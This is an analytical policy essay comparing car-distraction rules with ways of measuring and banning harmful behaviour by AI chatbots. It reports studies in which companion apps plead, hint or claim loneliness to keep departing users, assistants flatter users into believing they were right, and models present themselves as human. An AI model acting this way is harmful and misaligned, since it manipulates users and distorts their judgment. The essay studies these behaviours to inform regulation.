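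Fang and colleagues report that the assigned type of chatbot or conversation had no overall effect on these outcomes, but that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The experiment can compare the effects of voice and text, which were randomly assigned, but it can't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes, because participants decided how much to use the chatbot and there was no group without one.

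Lonely people may simply use assistants more. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 200 were lonely before they opened the app. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, and so do one in eight of the others. That makes 200 heavy users, 100 of them lonely, and 800 light users, 100 of them lonely. Loneliness is four times as common among heavy users (50 percent against 12.5), although the assistant hasn't made anyone lonelier. A time limit would help none of these users and might take away company that some of them value.

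A fairer test assigns some people to use a chatbot and others not to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion every day or play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Among the people who chatted, those who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. These links are again correlations, because the trial did not control how humanlike people found the chatbot.

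A null result from a trial this small doesn't rule out harm. With about 90 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and an effect half that size could still matter across hundreds of millions of users. Three weeks may also be too short for someone to drift away from friends.

Other trials point toward a benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial at several institutions in which loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but more steeply among people who had the AI program. The program was designed to improve mental health, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant whose maker wants people to come back. But it shows an AI product can reduce loneliness, and a rule that counted every extra minute of use as harm would penalize such a product.

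The strongest recent evidence in the other direction comes from users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed them twice and found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. Surveying the same people twice is better than surveying them once because it helps researchers see what came first. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use the app, so a breakup or a move to a new city could have caused both the heavier use and the lower wellbeing. They also changed a key question between the surveys. People chose one main purpose for using the app in the first survey and rated four purposes separately in the second.

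*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who are becoming attached to them, summarizes a wider literature that is just as divided. Several studies link the use of AI companions to greater loneliness on average and find a subgroup of users who become more emotionally dependent. Others find that talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness about as much as human contact does. Both findings could be true, for different people or for the same person at different times.

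Counting messages has the same weaknesses as counting minutes, and the count also depends on how people divide what they say into messages. Someone fixing a spreadsheet might send 60 short messages in an hour, while someone in distress might send three long ones. Switching from typing to speech would also change the count, even if the conversation were otherwise the same.

On this evidence, time spent doesn't justify a hard limit for adults in general. It may be good enough for a mild step such as a break reminder, which does little harm when it is mistaken, and for identifying heavy users for researchers to study more closely.

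### Emotional reliance

Reliance is closer to a harm than time spent is, and it can grow while loneliness falls. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group that earlier researchers called "satisfied dependents," who reported less loneliness but also more problematic use. If a regulator measured only loneliness, a product that created many such users would look like a success. The harm may appear later, when the company changes the product. Some Replika users felt intense loss when the company altered their companion or ended the relationship, and some ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

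Researchers usually measure reliance by surveying people. This works in a trial, but a limit on products based on survey scores would be unfair because the scores depend on who the customers are. A companion app that attracts isolated people would score worse than a tax assistant even if it treated them well, and its maker could improve the score by turning them away. Reliance also isn't always bad. Many people rely on a friend or a diary, and surveys have trouble distinguishing support people value from dependence they don't want.

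Measuring what the assistant does makes more sense. In *CoMPASS*, simulated conversations run for many turns, until the user has withdrawn from other people and treats the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life. The test measures whether the chatbot reinforces this withdrawal and dependence. For example, a sound reply could be kind about the user's feelings while encouraging them to call their sister, whereas a bad one would agree that nobody else understands them. *CoMPASS* argues that encouraging such extreme dependence is wrong whichever side is right about companion apps in general.

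That argument is persuasive, and it avoids the problem of lonely customers, because every product can be tested on the same conversations. But the cases are deliberately extreme, so a chatbot might pass them all and still become a little too important to many people. The studies of companion use also don't show how much less dependent people would become if chatbots stopped encouraging dependence. The measure therefore rests on a plausible judgment about good conduct, with less evidence behind it than NHTSA had for its glance measure.

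### Unwarranted agreement

For sycophancy, by contrast, experiments have changed the suspected cause and measured the effects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the Washington Examiner article, reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total.

In the first experiment, 804 people read about a conflict posted on a Reddit forum and imagined being the person whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. Participants then saw an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the assistant to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial products and another not to be sycophantic.

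Afterward, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing:

| Effect of the sycophantic version, compared with the other | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

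The effects were about half as large or less when people discussed their own lives, probably because they knew more about the conflict than they could learn from any reply. These smaller effects are the better guide to ordinary use, and they are still notable for one short conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed the results, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a few gullible people. They also found that the sycophantic assistant mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may explain the effect.

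Participants trusted the sycophantic version more and rated its replies about 9 percent higher in quality, so satisfaction scores would not have revealed the damage to their judgment. A time limit would not have caught it either, because eight rounds of conversation fit within almost any daily cap.

The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized, and didn't check whether the effect lasted. Both groups received an AI reply, so it is unclear whether flattery made people more stubborn or the franker replies made them more conciliatory. If only the franker replies had an effect, then sycophancy deprives people of a benefit but leaves them no worse off than if they had kept the problem to themselves.

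The word "unwarranted" is also harder to justify for the real conflicts than for the imagined ones. Forum readers had already decided who was wrong in the imagined conflicts, but in the real ones the researchers heard only one side and had deliberately asked for ambiguous situations. Some of those participants may have been right, and an assistant that talked them into apologizing would not have helped them. The live experiment therefore shows that agreement changes minds, but only the imagined one shows this happening in cases where outsiders had judged the participant's side to be wrong.

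A usable measure has to count agreement only where there is good reason to think the user is mistaken. It also has to count cases where the assistant wrongly disagrees, because otherwise a company could get a perfect score with an assistant that contradicts everyone.

### Matching the measure to the harm

Unwarranted agreement is the best candidate for measuring damage to people's judgment. The evidence that it changes what people believe and intend comes from randomized experiments. That is stronger evidence than NHTSA had for glances, since nobody can ethically assign drivers to look away in traffic. But NHTSA could link glances to actual crashes, while researchers have not yet linked agreement to broken relationships or lost savings. For dependence, the best candidate is how often an assistant encourages it, though the support for this is weaker. For loneliness, no measure of the product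 is good enough yet, because the trials found either no overall effect or a benefit, and the evidence of harm is correlational.

Time still helps estimate how much harm a product does overall, much as total eyes-off-road time measures exposure. Suppose each user of one assistant brings it 20 personal problems a month and is in the wrong in five of them. If the assistant takes the user's side in 10 percent of those five, each user gets bad support once every two months on average. Users of another assistant each bring it only eight problems a month and are in the wrong in two, but it takes their side in half of those cases, so they get bad support once a month. The second product does twice the harm with less than half the use, but a cap on use would penalize the first.

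These sums count every mistake equally, but some mistakes do more harm than others. Siding with someone about who should have done the dishes matters less than agreeing that they should stop taking their heart medication. Assistants may be easier to regulate than cars in this respect. Someone testing a touchscreen can't know when the car ahead will brake, but people often tell an assistant that they are about to do something serious, as the woman with the candle shop did when she wrote that she would give notice on Friday. A test could concentrate on conversations like hers and require much lower rates of unwarranted agreement in them than in small talk.

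## Features banned without a test

NHTSA's glance test works only on tasks that end, so the agency recommended locking out some functions without testing them. A similar list for AI assistants could include pleading with users who say goodbye, sending unprompted messages to bring them back, tracking streaks, and claiming to be lonely. The evidence is strongest for pleading at goodbyes, and Washington and Oregon have already passed laws against such manipulative tactics. These bans are much easier to enforce on interface features than on wording, because the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and useful in another.

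### Why some functions skip the test

NHTSA put functions such as video, scrolling text and typed messages on its lockout list for several reasons. Governments already discouraged or prohibited some activities, such as texting at the wheel. Under industry guidelines, carmakers were already supposed to disable others, such as video, in a moving car. And some functions are meant to attract the eye and could continue indefinitely, so a timed test can't measure how distracting they are.

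Testers can time how long a driver takes to enter an address because the task ends when the address is entered. A driver can keep watching videos for the whole drive, so the result would depend on when testers chose to stop. A video player might pass if they stopped after 10 seconds but would fail if they stopped after 10 minutes.

Most carmakers opposed the list. The Alliance wanted lockouts chosen by data about crash risk, "not by name or belief." Ford argued that the limits on glances would rule out text messaging anyway. Nissan wanted to reserve lockouts for tasks that are hard to define or that the tests can't evaluate. NHTSA replied that there was too little crash data on the new devices, and that some tasks don't belong in a moving car even if testers can time them.

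Open-ended conversation with an assistant has no natural end, so it has the same measurement problem as video. But a regulator can't ban it without banning the product, so a list of banned features for assistants would have to name particular tactics within a conversation.

### From character counts to categories

NHTSA's 2012 proposal would have let a driver read at most 30 characters in a task and press at most six buttons to enter text. Both limits proved problematic.

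The reading limit came from Japanese guidelines, and a Japanese character can carry much more meaning than a Roman letter. The Alliance gave two examples of 30-character Japanese messages that took 93 and 133 characters in English. Toyota showed a radio screen whose six preset buttons, at five characters each, used up the 30-character limit and left no characters to show what was playing. For typing, the proposal assumed that each button press takes 2 seconds, and NHTSA conceded that it had offered no data for this.

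NHTSA couldn't lock out all reading, because drivers need to see the clock and the name of the radio station. It couldn't easily test all reading either, because a test uses an input of typical length and nobody knows the typical length of everything a screen might show. It therefore dropped numeric limits and banned whole categories of reading and typing, such as web pages and messages, however short the text. It used the timed test for dialing a phone number and reading other short texts. NHTSA's head, David Strickland, told a Senate hearing that a car could still read text aloud because that is "like a radio," according to Radio World's *Radio, In-Vehicle CE Guidelines*.

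The exemptions also depended on what a function was for:

- **Maps.** Carmakers feared that the proposal would ban ordinary moving maps. NHTSA explicitly allowed flat maps for navigation but advised against satellite images, photorealistic images and 3D views. It drew on a 1995 federal report that put the time to find a street at 2.1 seconds plus 0.38 seconds for each road shown. That makes 4 seconds with five roads and 11.6 seconds with 25.
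- **Pictures for choosing.** Honda tested 20 people on recognizing album covers and found that 85 percent of glances lasted no more than 1.73 seconds. NHTSA objected that Honda hadn't compared covers with plain text. It settled on a compromise in which a picture may help the driver choose an album but has to disappear once the driver has chosen.
- **Rear video.** Drivers may watch the area behind the car while reversing or hitching a trailer. The picture should go off once the car reaches 10 mph going forward, or has traveled 10 meters or 10 seconds since leaving reverse.

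A list of banned features for assistants would probably develop in a similar way. A limit of two emotional sentences per conversation, for example, would measure the wrong thing, as the character limit did. It makes more sense to ban a specific tactic and exempt the uses that help people.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Goodbyes are the best-documented candidate for a ban without a test. They also give an open-ended conversation a clear end, because the user has just said they want to stop.

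*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that users said goodbye in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 percent of those in two newer datasets. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. A rule about goodbyes would therefore miss most conversations but cover many of those with the most engaged users.

They then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people classified the replies. Five of the apps, all of which sold premium features, responded manipulatively in 374 of 1,000 cases. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31 percent and Character.ai at 26.5 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative.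 The abstract calls these "real farewells," but GPT-4o simulated the user in every chat. The rates come from short, friendly chats with a simulated new user and could differ for someone who has used an app for a year.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, with the neutral reply made plainer, and rated several things, including how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

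| Reply to the goodbye | Later messages, on average | Extra seconds in the chat | Wish to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

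Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint was by far the most effective, and people who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read the neutral farewell. The risk of losing customers may deter companies from making chatbots that beg or threaten, but it would do little to deter hinting. A ban would therefore add the most protection against the mildest tactics, which are also the hardest to define.

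In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the comparison group did. Not all the extra messages reflected interest. Of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite.

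The harm to each person was small. Even the hint held people for only about 80 seconds longer than the neutral farewell, and the participants were paid and told to say goodbye. The stronger argument for a ban is that the tactic overrides the user's clearly stated wish to leave and offers nothing in return. NHTSA's principle that the driver should control the pace of an interaction applies here with little change.

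### Claims of feeling, messages and streaks

In some of the manipulative goodbyes, the chatbot also claimed to have feelings. In the pleading reply, which the researchers took from a real app, the chatbot tells the user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Replies implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot made up 21 percent of the manipulative ones, or about 8 percent of all replies from the five apps. In the experiment, pleading increased use the least and gave people a strong wish to quit. The evidence that a chatbot's claims of loneliness keep people talking is therefore weak, at least for people new to the chatbot. Such claims may work better on someone who has grown attached to it, which the study didn't test.

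General-purpose models make similar claims. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 660 prompts, written with the help of language models, to elicit six kinds of manipulative or harmful behavior. Three of the same models judged the 9,240 replies. The judges were generally consistent in how they compared the companies' models, but the Gemini judge was more lenient toward Gemini models when judging whether they favored their maker's products, one of the six behaviors. On prompts about the chatbot's nature, the models presented themselves as a person or as something other than a chatbot 35 percent of the time on average. The rate was 1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76 percent for Mixtral 8x7B.

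In this test, "user retention" means trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. On prompts designed to elicit this behavior, models showed it 77 percent of the time on average, from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. The term doesn't refer to goodbyes, and the test didn't measure whether anyone used a model longer as a result.

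These rates don't show how often the behavior occurs in everyday use, because the prompts were meant to provoke it. Companies have also since replaced the models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier. The results are still useful for drafting a ban. Models from the same company tended to behave alike, which suggests that training choices affect the behavior and that companies can reduce it. A definition as broad as "fostering friendship" would cover most replies to such prompts, including some that are merely warm. Kran and colleagues cite research in which humanlike chatbots eased loneliness and helped people talk about their problems.

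Neither study tested unprompted messages or streaks, which count consecutive days of use and reset after a missed day. Kran and colleagues only suggest that nagging could appear in apps that send notifications. Some notifications are also welcome, such as a medication reminder the user asked for. Until there is better evidence, an off switch seems more appropriate than a ban, at least for adults. The CHATBOT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in April 2026, would take this approach for children by letting parents disable rewards and push notifications, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026).

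### What the new state laws prohibit

California passed the first broad state law on companion chatbots for minors in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires disclosures and break reminders. *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that the California law lacks the stronger prohibitions on manipulative engagement techniques that Washington and Oregon adopted. Oregon enacted its law on March 31, 2026, a week after Washington (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will interpret them.

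Washington's list of techniques resembles a lockout list. It applies when a company knows that a user is under 18 or directs its chatbot at minors. The version that the House passed, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), names eight techniques that prolong an emotional relationship:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"
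- imitating a romantic partner
- simulating "distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to leave, cut back or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to come back often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

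The item on loneliness is well drafted. It applies only to sadness in response to the user's wish to leave, so a fictional character can still be sad in a story. Such a response is also easier to recognize than manipulation in general. The item on praise is much vaguer because someone has to decide how much praise is excessive.

The word "designed" also creates a loophole. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* leaves open whether companies wrote the manipulative goodbyes into their products or the models learned them in training. If training on engagement produced them, a company could truthfully say that nobody designed them. A ban should therefore describe what the assistant does, regardless of its maker's intent.

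The list also doesn't clearly cover the most effective reply in the experiment, the hint at one more thing to say, which involves no distress, loneliness or guilt. The reply might count as discouraging a break, and the eight items are only examples, but a company could plausibly argue that it is allowed.

The legislature also softened the ban. As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* required companies to "prohibit the use" of such techniques. The House version requires "reasonable measures to prohibit" them, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes the enacted law in similar terms. The softer wording is realistic because no company can guarantee every sentence a language model writes. But it shifts the argument from what the chatbot wrote to whether the company's measures were reasonable.

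By August 2026 there were nearly 100 state chatbot bills, according to Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose objects that many proposals rely on "nebulous definitions" of harm and copy failed rules for social media, and would rather give parents better controls. Naming specific techniques in a ban answers part of this objection, because a company can work out what it means to simulate loneliness when a user leaves but would have to guess what counts as "harmful engagement."

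### Drafting a ban on discouraging users from leaving

If a regulator wanted to ban the tactics in the farewell study for users of all ages, the simplest rule would be that an assistant must not discourage a user from leaving.

The draft forbids replies that discourage a user from leaving, even when they are useful. For example, if a programmer says goodbye, the assistant may not reply, "Before you go, your code still has a bug." Most programmers would want to know about the bug, so an assistant that kept quiet to follow the rule would leave its user worse off.

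A second draft bans only emotional appeals at a goodbye. This allows the warning about the bug, but it also allows "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," the reply that kept people in the conversation longest. Both replies open with the same words and neither expresses any feeling, but only the warning tells the user something worth knowing.

A third draft can use another difference, which is whether the assistant withholds the information. After a goodbye, the assistant:

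- must acknowledge that the user is leaving
- must not plead, threaten, or express hurt or disappointment
- must not ask a question or hint at something without stating it
- may add one fact that matters to the user's task or safety, if it states the fact in full

This draft covers all six tactics from the study, as well as the original warning, which mentions a bug without identifying it and so forces the programmer to ask. The assistant could comply by writing, "Goodbye! One thing to fix: line 14 crashes if the list is empty." That reply is also better because the programmer can read it and leave.

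Under the draft, an assistant could still add a trivial warning to every goodbye, because it can find some flaw in almost any code. Someone would have to judge whether each fact matters. The draft also needs an exception for emergencies. If a user says goodbye in a way that suggests suicide, the assistant should ask whether they are safe and direct them to help. Washington's bill separately requires companies to have a procedure for such cases.

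A company could also evade a ban on farewell tactics by putting the hint in earlier replies. If every reply ends with a cliffhanger, the user may never say goodbye. The ban would therefore need a companion rule on hooks in ordinary replies, where the user hasn't said they want to leave and it is harder to decide which hooks to prohibit.

### Checking a button and checking a sentence

To check a video lockout, an inspector shifts the car out of Park and tries to play a film. The result should be the same for every driver if the car model and software are the same. A streak counter is nearly as simple to check. The inspector can use the app for a few days to see whether a counter appears, and the company can show where its software switches the feature off.

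An assistant writes its replies during the conversation, so an inspector can't read them in advance and has to sample conversations instead. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes, which is a good result, but a chatbot that manipulated users in 1.5 percent of goodbyes would get the same result in about one of every 20 tests that size. With a million goodbyes a day, that rate would mean 15,000 manipulative replies.

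Someone also has to judge each reply. The two people who classified the farewells agreed almost completely, so blatant tactics at a fixed moment are not hard to recognize. The warning about the bug is harder to judge, because the judge has to read the code to know whether the bug exists. To assess "nobody understands you like I do," the judge would need to know what the user had said about friends and family.

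Regulators can avoid some of these judgments by regulating the interface around the sentence. NHTSA did this with album covers when it recommended that every cover disappear once the driver had chosen, so nobody had to decide which covers were too interesting. An assistant's app could have a button that ends the conversation at once, with no reply from the model. If the assistant had noticed a bug, the app could save a note for the user's next visit. An inspector could check the button in a minute, but it wouldn't help people who type their goodbyes.

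## Whether to count by task, session or day

A 12-second limit means little unless it specifies when counting starts and stops. NHTSA counts the seconds within each task, such as entering a destination, and starts again from zero for the next. Conversations with an assistant seldom divide neatly into tasks. A regulator would probably do best to count flattery per problem a user brings to the assistant, and time per day. The reminder rules in California, New York and China are based on continuous use instead, so a pause may reset the count.

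### What counts as one task in a car

*Explanatory Material About the Definition of a Task* (Angell, Perez and Garrott, 2013) uses more than 40 examples from four vehicles to explain how NHTSA's 2012 proposal defined a task. The explanations aren't official policy, but they show how a tester would apply the definition. A testable task is a sequence of operations that leads to a goal by one specific method. The driver normally continues until they reach the goal, which must be a device state that a tester can check, such as "radio on."

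One of their examples is entering the address 1040 South Elm Street, Greenlee, Indiana, on a touchscreen. The tester first puts the system in a fixed start state, such as its home screen, and teaches the participant the method. The tester then states the goal and ends the instruction with the word "now," which starts the clock. The participant opens the navigation screen, chooses to enter an address, enters the state and city, then the street, then the house number, and presses "Go." The task's end state is when the device begins to give directions, and the clock stops when the participant says "done."

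Testers ignore any glance at the screen before "now" or after "done," even if the participant was already looking for the right button. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out some of the task's visual demand, but they preferred a rule that every tester would apply in the same way.

A driver could also pick an address from a list of previous destinations. This reaches the same kind of goal by a different method, so it counts as a separate task and needs its own test. Angell and colleagues think every method the designers intended should pass, because drivers often can't tell which one is easiest. In their hypothetical test record, none of 24 participants can enter a destination by keypad within the 12-second limit, so the car locks that method out.

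Testers end a task where a driver would be content to stop. Few people stop after dialing an area code, so dialing the whole number is one task. For the same reason, a carmaker can't test entering the street name and entering the house number separately and allow 12 seconds for each. But choosing a restaurant from a list and then reserving a table there are two tasks, because each achieves something the driver wants. The reservation gets its own test and 12 seconds, even though it can't start until the driver has chosen a restaurant.

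### How splitting a task gets around the limit

Suppose a carmaker has a feature that finds a restaurant and reserves a table in one sequence, but it fails the test because the driver has to look away from the road for 16 seconds. The carmaker splits it into two tasks, one to save a restaurant and one to open the saved entry and reserve a table. Each takes 9 seconds and passes, but a driver who wants to reserve a table must now look away for 18 seconds instead of 16.

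Checking where a driver would stop prevents the crudest splits, since no driver wants to stop halfway through saving an address, but it can't prevent this split, because some drivers would stop after saving the restaurant.

The split may also help drivers. Angell and colleagues cite a 1927 study that found interrupted people had a strong urge to finish what they were doing, and later work suggesting that people try harder as they near a goal. A driver halfway through a reservation may therefore keep looking at the screen when traffic gets worse. A real stopping point after 9 seconds makes it easier to leave the rest until the car is parked.

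Drivers can also string tasks together themselves. Angell and colleagues excluded these strings from the tests because researchers had not yet analyzed them in everyday driving data, and because open-ended activity has no specific goal that a tester can time. They also advised testers to use typical inputs, such as city names of 9 to 12 letters, rather than the worst case imaginable.

The 12-second limit doesn't account for how often a driver does a task, although NHTSA recognized that a mild distraction repeated often can be as risky as a more severe one. A 4-second task passes even if the driver does it ten times on a trip and looks away for 40 seconds in total, while a 13-second task fails even if the driver does it only once. Angell and colleagues mention frequency only as a factor that carmakers may wish to consider in addition to the guidelines.

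### Why conversations don't fit the definition

The car rules' definition of a task fits some uses of an assistant well. If someone asks the assistant to book a train ticket, a tester can check whether the ticket exists, and the user will normally stop once they have it. The definition fits advice and companionship badly, because no state of the device shows when a user has finished thinking about a divorce, for example.

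Goals also change partway through a conversation. Someone who asks for a recipe may mention that they are cooking for an ex-husband and end up talking about the marriage. In a car test, the tester sets the goal and discards the trial if the participant departs too far from the intended steps. If a test of assistants discarded every conversation in which the goal changed, it would lose many of the conversations where flattery and dependence matter most.

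The assistant can also propose the next goal by ending any answer with an offer that suits the user and the moment. A navigation system may offer to reserve a table at the restaurant it has found, but it has a limited set of such offers, which testers can list. Ending an answer on a cliffhanger probably works through the same urge to finish that keeps drivers looking at a half-entered address.

If every offer the user accepted started a new task with a new limit, an assistant could prolong a conversation all evening without exceeding any limit. This is task splitting again, but the product does it during the conversation. A rule could prevent it by counting whatever the assistant proposes as part of the user's original goal. New questions from the user would still start a new count.

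### One evening counted four ways

Suppose a tenant opens an assistant at 7:00 p.m. for help with a letter to his landlord about a broken heater. The letter takes 20 minutes and 8 replies. The assistant then offers to work out how much compensation he could ask for, which takes 10 minutes and 4 replies. He mentions that his brother thinks he is overreacting, and he and the assistant discuss the brother for an hour, over 20 replies.

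At 8:30 the tenant stops to make dinner. He comes back at 9:30 and talks about his brother for another hour, and the assistant replies 18 times. The assistant takes the tenant's side without good reason in 5 of its replies about the brother, 3 before dinner and 2 after.

| Unit | Number that evening | Length | Number with unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 50 | 3 minutes on average | 5 (10%) |
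| Goal | 3 | 2 hours for the longest | 1 (33%) |
| Session | 2 | 1.5 hours for the longest | 2 (100%) |
| Day | 1 | 2.5 hours | 1 (100%) |

A reply is the easiest unit to count because it has a clear start and end. But a company could lower the rate without improving the advice by having the assistant split harmless answers into shorter ones. If the 45 harmless replies became 90, the rate would fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

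Counting by goal avoids this, because all 38 replies about the brother count as one. It also matches the harm better. The harm is that the tenant goes to bed wrongly convinced that his brother is being unfair, and five flattering replies may not do five times the damage of one. But someone has to decide where a goal begins. If the assistant's offer about compensation counts as part of the letter, the evening has two goals instead of three, and the rate is 50 percent instead of 33.

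The number of sessions depends on how long a pause must be to end one. In the table, a pause of at least an hour ends a session. If the minimum were two hours, the tenant would have had a single session.

Counting by day accounts for pauses and repeated short visits, which the car limit misses. A reminder set for two hours of use would never reach the tenant if the clock restarted after dinner, but would reach him at 10:00 p.m. if the clock covered the whole day. A rolling 24 hours would work better than a calendar day, because midnight would otherwise split a conversation that ran from 10:00 p.m. to 2:00 a.m. into two short ones. But a day groups the exchanges involving the letter with those involving the brother, so it is a poor unit for judging advice.

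### Rules that count time

California, New York and China all require reminders at intervals. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires break reminders only for users the company knows are minors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed what appears to be an earlier version, which would have required regular notices for users in general.

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant that people also use for company may therefore fall under the law.

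New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), applies to users of AI companions and isn't limited to minors. It requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human, but it doesn't require a suggestion to take a break. It took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

China's rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work and study tools that don't offer such interaction. Accounts differ on who gets the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm summary, ties it to users who show signs of dependence. But City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the rules, separates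 it from the pop-ups for dependent users, as does Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The reminder therefore probably applies to every user of these services.

OpenAI voluntarily added break reminders to ChatGPT that appear during long sessions. The company planned to keep adjusting when and how they appear, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*.

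| Rule | Who gets the reminder | When | Message | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Known minors | At least every 3 hours of a continuing interaction | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Users of AI companions | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every 3 hours | You are not communicating with a human | In force since November 5, 2025 |
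| China | Users of emotional companion services | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Pay attention to how long you have spent | In force since July 15, 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Users in long sessions | OpenAI decides | Take a break | Voluntary |

Neither California's law nor China's rules define how long a pause has to be before use stops being continuous. If ten minutes is enough, a teenager in California could chat for 2 hours and 50 minutes, stop for ten minutes, and chat for another 2 hours and 50 minutes without getting a break reminder.

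The unit also affects the penalties. Californians injured because a company broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day, but users can't sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

A company that fails to remind 10,000 users on one day would owe at least $10 million in California if all of them were minors who sued and could show an injury. In New York, it would owe at most $15,000 if the daily maximum covers all its violations together.

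### Whether reminders change behavior

Sending a reminder is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that anyone took a break. The New York lawmaker Alex Bores argued that people know they are talking to AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment, according to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). This is plausible, but if users already know they are talking to AI, the reminder gives them no new information and can only work by interrupting them. People may learn to dismiss it without reading it.

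California doesn't require companies to find out whether anyone takes a break after a reminder. Their annual reports to the state, which begin in July 2027, will cover referrals to crisis services and procedures for suicidal users, but not breaks. China's rules are more promising because they require safety assessments to cover how long people use a service. Regulators could compare those figures before and after a company introduces reminders.

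Video streaming services and social networks also use break reminders, as 9to5Mac notes, but that doesn't show the reminders work. Even good results from those products might not carry over to chatbots, because leaving a conversation can feel rude in a way that closing a video doesn't. The experiment on manipulative goodbyes showed that a single chatbot message can delay people who are about to leave. A break reminder has to get people to stop when they want to continue, which is probably harder.

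A company could test this on its own product by showing the reminder to a randomly chosen half of its users. It would have to count use over the whole day. If the reminder made people leave 15 minutes sooner but they came back later for an extra 20 minutes, their sessions would get shorter while their total use went up by 5 minutes.

OpenAI says it measures success by return visits, not session length. A break reminder that split one long session into two might therefore improve that measure, so OpenAI's reminders are weak evidence that it has stopped optimizing for engagement.

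### Long sessions that people want

Time limits can cut short sessions that do a lot of good. A student may spend four hours working through a statistics course with an assistant, and someone sitting up with a dying parent may want company all night. A three-hour cutoff would leave both without help when they still needed it, and would not improve the advice they had already received.

The usual answer is that the student can dismiss a reminder in two seconds and carry on. This is a good defense, especially since the evidence that time itself causes harm is weak. But it also makes a reminder much weaker than a lockout, because the assistant can be just as engaging for the next three hours after showing it.

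Even a prompt can break the student's concentration in the middle of a proof. The person at the bedside could find it hurtful to be told at 3 a.m. that they aren't talking to a human, though the notice might also lead them to call a friend.

Exempting work and study tools avoids some of these interruptions, but many people use one assistant for everything. The tenant's letter was a kind of work, but the two hours he spent talking about his brother were not. A prompt would be less disruptive if the assistant waited until the user finished a task, just as a driver can stop more easily after saving a restaurant than halfway through entering an address. The prompt would also be more informative if it gave the total for the day.

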